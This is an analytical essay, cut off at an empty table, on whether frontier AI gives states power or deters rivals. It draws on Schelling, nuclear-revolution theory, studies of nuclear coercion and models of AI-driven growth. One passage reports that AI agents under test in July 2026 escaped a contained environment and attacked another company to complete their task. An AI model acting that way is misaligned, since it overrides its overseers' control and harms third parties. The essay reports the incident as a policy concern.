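# Is Advanced AI a Source of Power or a Deterrent?

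## What does it mean for a capability to give power or to deter?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. Governments and strategists broadly agree that these systems will affect relations between states but disagree about how. Some see frontier AI as a source of strategic power, which is a state's ability to get what it wants from other states through wealth, force or control of things they need. Others think its main effect, like that of nuclear weapons, is to deter, which means keeping other states from acting by convincing them that the action would probably fail or do them more harm than good.

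The difference matters for policy. A government that expects AI to give it power has reason to build it quickly, use it and keep rivals from getting it, while one that sees AI as a deterrent has reason to acquire enough to deter rivals, protect it from attack, and perhaps accept that rivals have it too. Most of the terms in this debate come from Cold War studies of military force.

### Four uses of military force

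In 1980 the American political scientist Robert Art divided the purposes of military force into defence, deterrence, compellence and swaggering.

Defence means warding off an attack and limiting the damage if one comes. A householder defends by bolting the door and forcing out a burglar who gets in anyway, and an air-defence crew defends by shooting down bombers. Art used the word more broadly than most people do, to include some first strikes. He counted both a pre-emptive attack on an enemy who is about to strike and a preventive attack on one who seems certain to strike later, when the balance of forces has moved in the enemy's favour.

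Deterrence works by influencing what the other side decides to do. A shopkeeper tries to deter theft by putting up a sign promising to prosecute thieves. In Cold War Berlin, the Western garrison deterred a Soviet advance because Soviet troops could not enter its part of the city without fighting it.

Compellence is the use of threats to make another party do something or stop doing something. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the American economist Thomas Schelling gives the example of a landlord who turns off the water and electricity to make a tenant leave. He also gives a military example from 1945, when French forces occupied a piece of northern Italy that France meant to annex. President Truman got them to withdraw by telling Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until they did.

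Swaggering is displaying power for prestige, as when a government parades missiles through its capital. *The Use of Force in the International System and its Contemporary Examples* (2023), an essay that applies Art's scheme to recent conflicts, classifies North Korea's conduct as swaggering.

Deterrence and compellence are easy to confuse, since both rely on threats. Schelling, who coined the word compellence, thought they differed mainly in timing and initiative. A state that deters prepares its threat and then waits, indefinitely if necessary, for the opponent to make the first move. A state that compels has to act first, set a deadline, say how far the opponent must go, and be able to stop when the opponent complies. Schelling added that a threat meant to end something already under way is much like compellence. So a government that warns a rival against starting an AI project is making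 a rather different threat from one that demands the closure of a project already running, even if both call it deterrence.

### Taking and hurting

Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, draws a second distinction that cuts across Art's list, between brute force and the power to hurt. A state uses brute force to take or hold what it wants regardless of what the other side prefers, whereas the power to hurt works by making the victim choose to give way to avoid pain.

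Schelling uses the example of a road intersection. The driver of a tank or a bulldozer can push through whatever anyone else wants. The driver of an ordinary car can only threaten a collision that would damage both vehicles, and hope that the other driver sees him and wants to avoid injury. Schelling's military example is Genghis Khan, who early in his career exterminated defeated enemies because he thought they would always be a danger. Later he forced captives, including the defenders' children and elderly fathers, to march ahead of his army so that they would be the first victims of any resistance.

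We cannot tell which of the two is going on from the weapon alone. At Verdun in 1916, the German army may have been firing shells to destroy the French infantry as a military obstacle, or firing the same shells to make the loss of sons and husbands so unbearable that France would give up.

Brute force succeeds when its owner uses it, and its value depends on the opponent's strength. The power to hurt is most successful when held in reserve, because a threat has already failed if its maker has to carry it out. An enemy's power to hurt also doesn't directly reduce one's own. Schelling wrote, "Opposing strengths may cancel each other, pain and grief do not," though he granted that a threat is harder to believe when the enemy can hit back. Much of the dispute about AI depends on this difference. If frontier AI works like brute force, its advantage comes from being ahead and disappears when a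 rival catches up. It might still be effective between equals if it works like the power to hurt.

Brute force is also limited to what needs no cooperation from the victim, and anyone who expects AI to bring dominance has to account for this. A state may be able to seize a strait by force alone, but if it wants trade, tribute or good conduct, it must give other people a reason to cooperate.

### What a deterrent threat needs

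Deterrence by punishment relies on the threat of retaliation that would make an attacker regret even a successful attack. Deterrence by denial relies on the prospect that the attack will fail. The shopkeeper's sign threatens punishment, while thick glass over the jewellery is denial. The American threat to kill a hundred million Soviet citizens in reply to a surprise attack was purely a threat of punishment because, as Schelling pointed out, it could do nothing to stop that attack. A well-manned and fortified border deters by denial, and here Schelling's two categories overlap, because the defender's brute strength discourages the attacker.

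Theorists often write the attacker's decision as a comparison. Let *p* be the chance, as the attacker sees it, that the defender carries out the threat, and *C* the cost to the attacker if that happens. Let *q* be the chance that the attack achieves its aim, and *B* the benefit if it does. The attacker holds back when

*p* × *C* > *q* × *B*

A threat of punishment raises the left side. Denial works on the right, by lowering *q*. The formula leaves out something important, however, because it takes for granted that an attacker who holds back suffers nothing. Suppose he fears punishment even if he behaves, and call that chance *r*. Restraint then spares him only the difference, and the condition becomes

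(*p* − *r*) × *C* > *q* × *B*

For example, an attack with a benefit of 100 and an even chance of success has an expected benefit of 50. If retaliation would do 200 in damage and is 40 per cent likely, the expected damage is 80, so the attacker holds back. But if he comes to believe that he has a 20 per cent chance of being hit even if he holds back, restraint reduces his expected damage by only 40. Attacking is now better for him, although the threat of retaliation is as strong as before.

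To deter, a defender needs the capability to do what it threatens, and the harm has to fall on something the target values. The threat also needs credibility, meaning that the target believes the defender would carry it out. Schelling observed that nobody doubted America's readiness to defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt its readiness to defend France. A state can make its threat more believable by giving up its own alternatives, as a commander does by burning the bridge behind his troops. A threat can work even if the defender would come off worse in the exchange, as when a pedestrian stops a truck by stepping in front of it.

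The defender must also communicate the threat, because it cannot influence a target who has not heard it or cannot tell which act would trigger it. The defender must also assure the target that it will be safe if it holds back. "One more step and I shoot" deters only someone who believes he will be safe if he stops. An enemy who expects to be attacked regardless has a reason to strike sooner.

These requirements can conflict. An automatic response is easier to believe in but harder to call off, so making a threat more credible may weaken assurance. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, adds that success always depends on how the adversary perceives the threat, and that adversaries differ in strategic culture and psychology. This is one reason coercion fails as often as it does.

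### What frontier AI consists of

Nuclear warheads are objects that a government can count, but a frontier AI capability is more spread out. At its centre is a model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Engineers train the model by running enormous quantities of text, code and other data through it, while an algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce the model's errors. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has that file and suitable computers can run the model. Copying the file costs next to nothing compared with training.

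Processing capacity, or compute, is needed both to train a model and to run it. Training a frontier model ties up a very large cluster of specialised chips. Running the model also takes chips, so the number of copies an owner can run at once depends on how many chips they have. A thief who had the weights but only a handful of chips could make little use of the model. Compute is very unevenly distributed. Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*, puts the American share of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips at about 75 per cent as of May 2025, and China's at 15 per cent.

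AI capability also depends on people and firms. Engineers know how to design the algorithms, prepare the data and find a model's weaknesses, and little of that knowledge is in the model file. The United States attracts the most talented researchers, while China trains close to half of the top tier, according to Segal. Most of this expertise is in private companies. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. It is therefore unclear who owns the capability in the way that a state owns its missiles. In late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon was in dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran.

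Even a complete set of these parts is not a weapon. Lonergan follows the political scientist Michael Horowitz in calling AI a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to nuclear weapons, because its military effects come through other things, such as intelligence analysis, advice to commanders, drones, and cyber operations. She also distinguishes two senses of "AI deterrence" that are easily confused. AI is a means of deterrence when a state relies on it to discourage an attack of any kind, and the object of deterrence when a state tries to discourage others from building or using AI.

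### The rival positions

How much people expect from AI as an instrument depends on how capable they think it will become. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three schools. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, to arrive soon and give whoever builds it first overwhelming power over everyone else. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect the same pace and scale, but think humanity will lose control of such systems and probably die out or end up permanently powerless. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many or most human tasks and speed up science and growth, without overturning the existing economic and military order.

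Two disagreements produce these schools. The first, about how fast and how far AI will progress, divides the replacement doctrine from the rest. Segal reports that many leaders of the frontier companies think superintelligence is possible within three to five years. Other researchers are more sceptical. The second disagreement, about whether AI can be controlled, is the only one that separates the dominance doctrine from the extinction doctrine. Control matters because a state that cannot steer its own system has gained neither power nor a deterrent. Amadori and colleagues concede that the schools overlap and that many experts hedge between them.

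The dominance doctrine is the strongest form of the view that AI is a source of power. On this view, once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, progress compounds, and even a small lead widens faster than followers can close it. The leader then uses its systems to develop military technology, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, coordinated drone swarms, missile defences, and automated factories to produce them in bulk. Eventually it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it can neutralise any opponent with little loss or risk to itself, shut down rival AI programmes by threat or by force, and hold that position indefinitely. The argument depends on every step, especially the early ones. But someone who rejects all of them can still hold a more modest version of the power view. If AI merely makes labour cheaper and research faster,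 the states that apply it best will grow richer and equip better armies, as early industrial powers did.

The opposing case is that advanced AI deters rivals from acting against the state that has it. A state with frontier AI could threaten retaliation, for instance in cyberspace, at a speed and scale that the target could not stop. It could also guard its own networks and forces so well that attacking them looks pointless. Governments that understand this leave it alone. When several states have such systems, fear of the others restrains each of them, and this restraint becomes the technology's most important effect, as many believe it was for nuclear weapons. The defence software company Palantir has claimed that AI opens a new era of deterrence. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, involves a different kind of deterrence, in which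 states threaten sabotage to discourage a rival from seeking AI dominance.

One technology might also both give power and deter. A navy that escorts merchant ships also discourages blockades, and Schelling noted that some military actions accomplish something by force and inflict coercive pain at once. There is a good case for this mixed position on AI, because a general-purpose technology has no single function. The same model might raise a factory's output, pick targets for a drone and find the holes in a government's software before an attacker does. Lonergan comes close to this position when she writes that there is no one "deterrence" and no one "military AI". But answering "both" can become a way of avoiding the question, so a defender of this position has to specify which applications give power, which deter, and under what conditions.

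### Five tests

The questions below follow from the theory above and make it possible to compare the positions. Each can have different answers for different uses of AI.

1. Does the capability yield gains when used? An instrument of power has to be usable, in peace or war, without ruinous cost to its owner. A pure deterrent does not.
2. Can its owner threaten its use credibly? The target has to believe that the owner both could and would act, and that holding back will keep it safe.
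3. Does it survive a first blow? If a rival can destroy the capability in a surprise attack, owning it may invite the attack. For AI the question applies separately to weights, chips, power supply and staff.
4. Does it keep its value once disclosed? Deterrence requires the owner to show something. Some capabilities suffer from being shown: a secret way into an enemy's network is worth little after the enemy has learned of it and closed the gap.
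5. Does it still protect its owner when rivals have it too? Strength cancels against strength, while the power to hurt can persist on both sides.

A capability that brings large gains when used, but works poorly once rivals have it too, is an instrument of power. It is worth racing for, and its value falls as others catch up. A capability that brings little when used is a deterrent if its owner can threaten credibly to use it and if it survives attack, still works after rivals learn about it, and still works when they have it too. Its owner has less reason to care who is ahead. If a capability brings large gains when used but cannot survive a first strike, its owner is tempted to use it early, and rivals are tempted to destroy it before that happens.

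## What made nuclear weapons deterrents, and does AI share it?

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a capability whose main purpose is to deter. No state has used one in war since August 1945, yet nine states keep them at great expense, largely so that others won't attack. Anyone who expects frontier AI to work the same way relies on an explanation of why nuclear weapons deter. The best-known explanation is the theory of the nuclear revolution, which has serious critics.

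### The nuclear revolution

In 1946, the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the American military had until then existed chiefly to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point quotes the line to illustrate how abruptly the bomb made strategists rethink their assumptions. The political scientists Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz later developed this idea into a full theory.

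The argument begins with the certainty and speed of nuclear destruction. Before 1945, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could inflict the worst harm on the enemy's civilians. A nuclear missile can destroy a city within about half an hour of launch, while the defending army is still intact. Leaders planning a conventional war can persuade themselves that they will win with few losses, but Waltz thought they could hardly make that mistake about a nuclear war.

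Defence against such an attack is poor. In the Second World War, air defences that shot down one bomber in ten could make a bombing campaign unsustainable, since the attacker had to come back night after night. But even if defences stop nine in ten nuclear warheads, an enemy that fires 100 still gets ten through, and each can destroy the centre of a city.

Retaliatory nuclear forces can survive an attack because nuclear powers put missiles in submarines, on trucks and in hardened silos. An attacker would have to find and destroy almost all of them at once. Strategists say a country has a secure second strike when its forces can absorb a first attack and still do unacceptable damage in return.

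Extra weapons therefore add little. Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 95 per cent of them. The remaining 50 could still devastate 50 cities. If the attacker builds enough new missiles to destroy 97 per cent, 30 warheads are left, so the attacker has spent a fortune and would still lose 30 cities. Brodie made this point in 1946, writing that if 2,000 bombs were enough to wreck an enemy's economy, it would hardly matter that the enemy had 6,000.

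Major war is then no longer worth starting. If the gain from a certain victory is 100 and the damage from nuclear retaliation is 100,000, any chance of retaliation above one in a thousand makes attacking worse than holding back, provided that holding back is safe. A threat of retaliation can therefore deter even when carrying it out would be close to suicidal, because the target cannot be sure it won't happen.

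Jervis concluded that nuclear-armed rivals would avoid war with each other, and that the side that cared more about a dispute would tend to prevail, regardless of how many warheads each had. According to *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, the core prediction of this argument is that the nuclear balance does not affect outcomes such as deterrence, and that rational states have no reason to monitor it.

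### The dissenters

According to *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, several scholars, including the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, find that states have constantly tried to cancel a rival's nuclear advantage and make its forces easier to destroy. Lieber and Press don't think this was a waste of money, as it would have been if second-strike forces were as safe as the theory requires. In their view, a state has to keep working to maintain a secure second strike, since more accurate missiles and better sensors, perhaps with the help of AI, can undo it.

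Jervis answered that states did pursue superiority, but that doing so was irrational. On this view, the theory still works as advice about what states should do, but it loses much of its value for predicting what they will do. Anyone who hopes that AI rivals will settle for "enough" needs the theory to predict behavior.

Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, objects on different grounds. He argues that even if both sides can retaliate, the one with more weapons would suffer less in a war. It can therefore run more risk in a crisis, so the other side tends to back down first. According to a summary by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for reviews of work on international security, Charles Glaser replies that Kroenig underestimates the ability of even the smaller arsenal to make the stronger side's society collapse. Glaser adds that in many crises between nuclear powers, neither side considers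 using nuclear weapons, so the size of their arsenals cannot affect the bargaining.

### What nuclear threats have achieved

*Standoffs*, a chapter of Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's 2017 book on nuclear coercion, tests whether nuclear weapons help states get their way by making threats. The data cover 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened force. Several states sometimes made a demand together, so the episodes yield 242 pairs of challenger and target, and the challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of those pairs. A threat counted as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

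Nuclear challengers succeeded 20 per cent of the time and non-nuclear challengers 32 per cent. Where only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 per cent, against 33 per cent for all other pairs. A statistical model that held constant conventional strength, the stakes and other factors estimated a 29 per cent chance of success for a nuclear challenger and 41 per cent for a non-nuclear one. That difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so there is no detectable benefit from nuclear weapons, but also no good evidence that they weaken threats. Larger arsenals did not help, and looser definitions of success did not change the result. Vietnam stayed in Cambodia in 1979 despite Chinese threats, and Argentina stayed on the Falkland Islands in 1982 until British forces removed it.

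Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons why nuclear weapons are poorly suited to coercion. They are no good for taking a town or rescuing hostages, and might destroy the thing in dispute. A state that used them to enforce a demand would face sanctions, isolation and new enemies. Finally, a challenger's survival is rarely at stake, whereas a defender's may be, so a nuclear threat can be credible in self-defence but not for extortion. Nuclear powers seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. According to *Threading the Needle* (2025), they have often relied on conventional military threats in crises with one another.

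Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, found nearly the opposite. Across 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises, the side with nuclear superiority was more likely to win. In a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, which also covers 52 pairings, he reports that states with nuclear superiority were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

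The studies disagree partly because they ask different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare nuclear with non-nuclear states and look only at explicit demands, while Kroenig compares larger with smaller arsenals and looks at which side got the better outcome. They also count different events. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 per cent of the crises in the standard database used for such studies contain no coercive threat. The database records the 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union. A military victory is also easy to mistake for a successful threat. Many studies count the 1991 Gulf War as a win for the United States, but it went to war because Iraq had rejected its ultimatum.

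Kroenig's result also looks fragile. Higgins et al. reran his analysis in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that the result did not hold under reasonable changes to the coding and the statistical model. They point to an assured second strike as what matters, which would favour Jervis.

Sechser and Fuhrmann face a different problem because states choose what to demand. In an example on the blog Duck of Minerva, strong states demand 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 per cent, and targets accept half the demands of each. The success rates are identical, but the strong states get three times as much. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states demand things that are harder to win, and found that 51 per cent of those states' demands concerned territory or leadership, against 72 per cent for non-nuclear states. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove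 it, because a demand about policy can also be large. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, Kyle Beardsley adds that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could bias the comparison.

Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both camps neglect this kind of selection. A state that sees a crisis coming and expects to lose can give way early. The crises that continue are then between well-matched opponents, and the nuclear balance no longer predicts the winner. But a target taken by surprise has no chance to give way beforehand, so a large nuclear advantage should help the challenger. In an earlier version of the paper, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), they put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 per cent.

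The evidence suggests only that nuclear weapons do not reliably help a state take things from others by threat. None of these studies measures deterrence directly, because attacks that governments decided against do not appear in lists of threats. A deterrent can also bring power indirectly. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review by the Arms Control Association, raises the possibility that a nuclear state can seize territory with ordinary troops, as Russia did in Ukraine, while fear of nuclear escalation discourages resistance.

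### The American monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had the bomb. If nuclear superiority ever gave a state leverage, it should have done so then. The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, made jokes about it and conceded very little. The Soviet Union then tightened its hold on Eastern Europe. It also rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. On one reading, it did so because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

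In June 1948 Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers, the type that had attacked Hiroshima, to Britain as a warning, though none of these planes could carry an atomic bomb. An airlift of food and coal kept the city going, and the Soviets lifted the blockade after eleven months.

The American nuclear monopoly achieved so little partly because the United States had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948, none of them assembled, and the Soviet army could probably have responded to a nuclear attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. A threat to destroy Soviet cities over the government of Poland would also not have been believable. The monopoly may have worked better as a deterrent, since Soviet fighters did not shoot down planes in the Berlin airlift, but it is hard to know what Stalin would have done without the American monopoly. It ended when the Soviet Union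 tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than American intelligence had expected.

### AI and the bomb compared

The failure of nuclear coercion is only weak evidence that a lead in AI would bring little leverage. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear coercion fails because nuclear weapons cannot capture anything and using them would do the user too much harm. A state can use AI to guide drones that help capture a town, or to run a factory, without becoming an outcast. But some of these differences also make AI less likely to deter as nuclear weapons do.

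The most important of these is whether a state can have enough. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is binary, since even an old, crude one changes a state's position in the world, while AI's value is continuous. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) similarly lists advantages that don't plateau among AI's differences from nuclear weapons.

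A nuclear state that can destroy its enemy's cities can tolerate a rival with a bigger arsenal, because it can still deter an attack. It is harder to see where a government could safely stop improving its AI. Even if its model has found a thousand flaws in its own networks, a better foreign model may find one it missed. Some tasks must have a ceiling, since no model can break into a network that has no flaws left. But nobody knows how close today's systems are to such ceilings, so no government can plan on reaching one.

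The second strike also depended on knowing roughly what the other side had. American and British weather aircraft detected the 1949 Soviet test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters. According to the essay from the Modern War Institute, some senior American officials still refused to believe it. The essay points out that there is unlikely to be a similar way to detect the first superintelligence. Governments may not agree that it exists until some time after it does. Rivals won't be deterred by a capability they cannot see, and if they overestimate it, fear may lead them to act early.

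A nuclear threat also works because its target knows from Hiroshima what a bomb would do. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that AI had not yet caused mass deaths. A government that threatened AI retaliation would therefore have to describe damage that no one had seen. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* compares the harm from AI to a nuclear winter, which would spread through connected systems in uncertain ways, rather than to the immediate effects of a nuclear attack. Its examples are disinformation and political polarisation. Such harm makes a poor threat, because the target can hope to adapt and the damage may spread back to whoever caused it. An attack on a power grid would be quicker and easier to threaten, but still far less certain to succeed than a warhead over a city.

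The Modern War Institute essay contrasts the instant effect of Hiroshima with electricity and the internet, which took years or decades to spread through economies. This compares the speed of an attack with the speed at which a technology arrives. The speed of arrival affects how soon governments might have to change their policies, but it has little to do with whether a finished capability deters, since a weapon that took thirty years to develop can still destroy a city in seconds.

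Nuclear weapons also make good deterrents because nobody uses them. Their first use in a war would be unmistakable, so everyone can understand a threat to retaliate for it. AI companies, however, depend on rapid and widespread use of their products, as the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons observes. Armies and intelligence services also use AI every day. A government that wants to deter "an AI attack" therefore has to say which of many routine acts it means, and a rival can keep trying acts that fall just short of those.

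Two other differences get a lot of attention but are less important for deterrence. One is that AI has many uses. Klyman and Piliero explain that a country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, whereas the AI system that helps chemists find a new drug might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. This makes nuclear non-proliferation a doubtful model for AI rules. But a technology with peaceful uses can still deter, as nuclear technology does. AI's peaceful uses matter mainly because a government that stopped developing AI once it felt secure would give up economic growth.

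AI also differs from nuclear weapons in being privately owned. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. He thinks it is too late for governments to monopolise AI.

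Private involvement alone need not weaken a deterrent. Contractors received a large part of the roughly $5.5 trillion that the United States spent on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. But it matters who can order a deterrent's use. An American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, whereas the government may need a company's cooperation to use a frontier model. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gave foreign governments some reason to doubt that companies would always cooperate.

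### Is the nuclear analogy still useful?

Scholars have used the nuclear case for many purposes besides deterrence. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on it for lessons about AI and sorted them into four problem areas:

- the early development and control of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed plans of the 1940s
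- international security and strategy, including deterrence and races between states
- international institutions and agreements, often with the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model
- safety regulation within a country, such as rules that make an operator prove that its risks are below a set level

The works Hatz covers draw different lessons from nuclear history. One study found that the physicist Leo Szilard's attempt to keep fission research secret before the war had limited or ambiguous success. Another concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even an AI laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas, leaving its owner little time for safety work before rivals caught up. A third warned that secrecy damages deliberation and trust. There is more agreement that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is not a weapon system,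 although there may be one in its military applications.

Politicians use the analogy more loosely. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the competition as "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy and that the government needs space and time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI.

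Part of her case is that nuclear weapons are under tighter control than AI. A president who might misuse them faces impeachment, removal under the 25th Amendment and officers who can refuse an unlawful order, while AI executives answer mainly to investors. The military also guards nuclear weapons against theft and accidental launch. In July 2026, by contrast, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a contained environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to complete their task. A government can hardly base a deterrent on a system that may attack someone without its permission.

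Gibbons also recalls that Albert Einstein's biggest regret was signing the 1939 letter that warned President Roosevelt of a possible German bomb. The fear behind the letter turned out to be exaggerated. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his advisers estimated that a bomb would take three or four years and come too late for the war. The United States was racing a country that had mostly stopped pursuing a bomb. The parallel with AI has limits, because Chinese companies are building frontier models. But building good models is not the same as racing to superintelligence, and a government that confuses the two could start the race it fears. A Manhattan Project also needs a clear end point, such as a working bomb, and AI may not have one.

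In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) distrusts historical analogies for AI because they tend to be comforting. People who compare AI with the nuclear arms race know that the superpowers managed that race, but it is a single case and might have gone otherwise.

Hatz defends the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons without claiming that the two technologies are alike. She argues that nuclear history offers well-developed concepts, warnings about what failed, and examples of governments seriously discussing radical proposals, and that the differences can also be instructive. She finds that writers on strategy value this history most as a precedent for a technology that forced a radical change in strategic thinking. The Modern War Institute essay likewise argues that no other body of strategic thought is as rich on problems such as mutual vulnerability and escalation.

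This is a good reason to study Brodie and Jervis, but not to adopt their conclusions. They reasoned from facts about nuclear weapons, and the facts about AI are different and still changing. Strategists needed years to get the reasoning right even for the bomb. Brodie saw in 1946 that the ability to retaliate was essential, but in the early 1950s American planners were still relying on bombers at overseas bases, where a surprise attack could have destroyed them on the ground.

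## How could AI become economic primacy?

Companies and governments can use AI every day and profit from it, whereas no state gets richer by firing a nuclear weapon. If one country gains much more than its rivals, its economy may become so large and productive that others have to deal with it on its terms, which would amount to economic primacy. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run shifts in economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons did. One example is the marine chronometer, a clock for finding longitude at sea. Its inventors meant it for merchant ships, but it also helped European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

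### From capability to national strength

AI systems would first take over work from people or help them do it faster. Some of that work is research, so AI might also speed up the invention of drugs, materials and machines. As firms in many industries adopted the systems and reorganised around them, a country's output would rise. Its government could then tax a larger economy to pay for arms, or use the country's importance as a buyer and seller to get concessions from other countries.

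Suppose an economy produces $30 trillion a year and its government spends 3 per cent of that, or $900 billion, on the military. If AI doubles output, the same 3 per cent comes to $1.8 trillion, without anyone having to accept a lower standard of living. The money may not buy twice as many ships, because the wages of soldiers and shipyard workers will probably rise too. But a rival whose economy still produces $30 trillion would have to spend 6 per cent of its output to match that budget.

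Better terms of trade are less certain. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay, imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. If only one American company sells such systems, it can charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gain. If several compete, most of the gain may go to the German firms. A lead in AI therefore gives a government limited bargaining power unless it can stop its own companies from undercutting each other.

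*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes five ways in which AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, could shift power between the United States and China. The first it lists is economic growth and productive capacity. The others are influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and political upheaval. The report assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, but concludes that building it would not automatically bring dominance. A state would have to apply AGI to specific valuable tasks, at a lower cost than the alternatives. For instance, a system that designs excellent warships adds little to a navy if its shipyards have no room to build them.

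Pruet and colleagues describe a similar gap between what AI can produce and what a country can use. By their rough estimate, the United States has more than five million AI chips, which could generate in a single day several times as much text as all the books ever written. They say this output has not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because the models aren't good enough or because nobody has worked out how to use so much of it. They suggest that governments measure how much model output of a given quality a country can sustain, and how long it would take to redirect its computers to a national purpose in an emergency.

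### The inventor's advantage

According to the economic side of the dominance doctrine, the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI would gain economic primacy. Its lead would compound, first in research and then, through robots, in physical work. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an early statement of this view, describes growth of tens of per cent a year as plausible and predicts that the leader's economy would dwarf its rivals' within a decade.

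Such growth would be unprecedented for a leading economy, and the argument for it is about labour. Today a country that doubles its machines but not its workers gets less than twice the output. If AI and robots can do the work, the country can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output, which pays for more labour. Forethought represents this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* *Y*₀ *t*)

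where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. In this equation the growth rate at any moment equals *k* times current output, so an economy three times as large grows three times as fast. If the smaller one grows at 2 per cent, the larger one grows at 6 per cent, and the gap widens as both accelerate. Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times its size.

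The equation treats each country as self-contained. If countries trade, the size of the trading bloc matters, and a bloc of all other countries would outgrow the United States, which has about a quarter of world output. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. It thinks the United States could reach that share through its AI lead, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

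But no country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. Forethought accepts that a sudden break in trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third, but thinks a leader might tolerate this loss if its economy were doubling at least once a year. The leader could also threaten a break to negotiate a better deal.

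Forethought takes copying by other countries more seriously. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling to foreigners, who would then build the new machines themselves. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid these very profitable sales. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. The most likely version is an American-led alliance that extends its export controls on AI chips.

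A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks this underrates the leader, because spying and leaks happen at a human pace. If a secret takes two years to leak and the leader is advancing at a hundred times the normal speed, the follower learns it after the leader has made two centuries' worth of ordinary progress. This is a good objection if research accelerates that much, but at anything like present rates of growth, a two-year delay matters far less.

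### How long a lead must last

Consider a country with a quarter of world output that begins to grow faster than the others, which continue to grow at 3 per cent a year. At the start its output is one third of everyone else's combined. If it grows at 10 per cent, that ratio after *t* years is

⅓ × (1.10 / 1.03)^*t*

The country passes half of world output when the ratio reaches 1, after about 17 years. The table also shows what happens if the others match its growth rate after two years.

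| Leader's annual growth | Years to pass half of world output | Relative gain if rivals match it after two years | Share of world output then |
|---|---|---|---|
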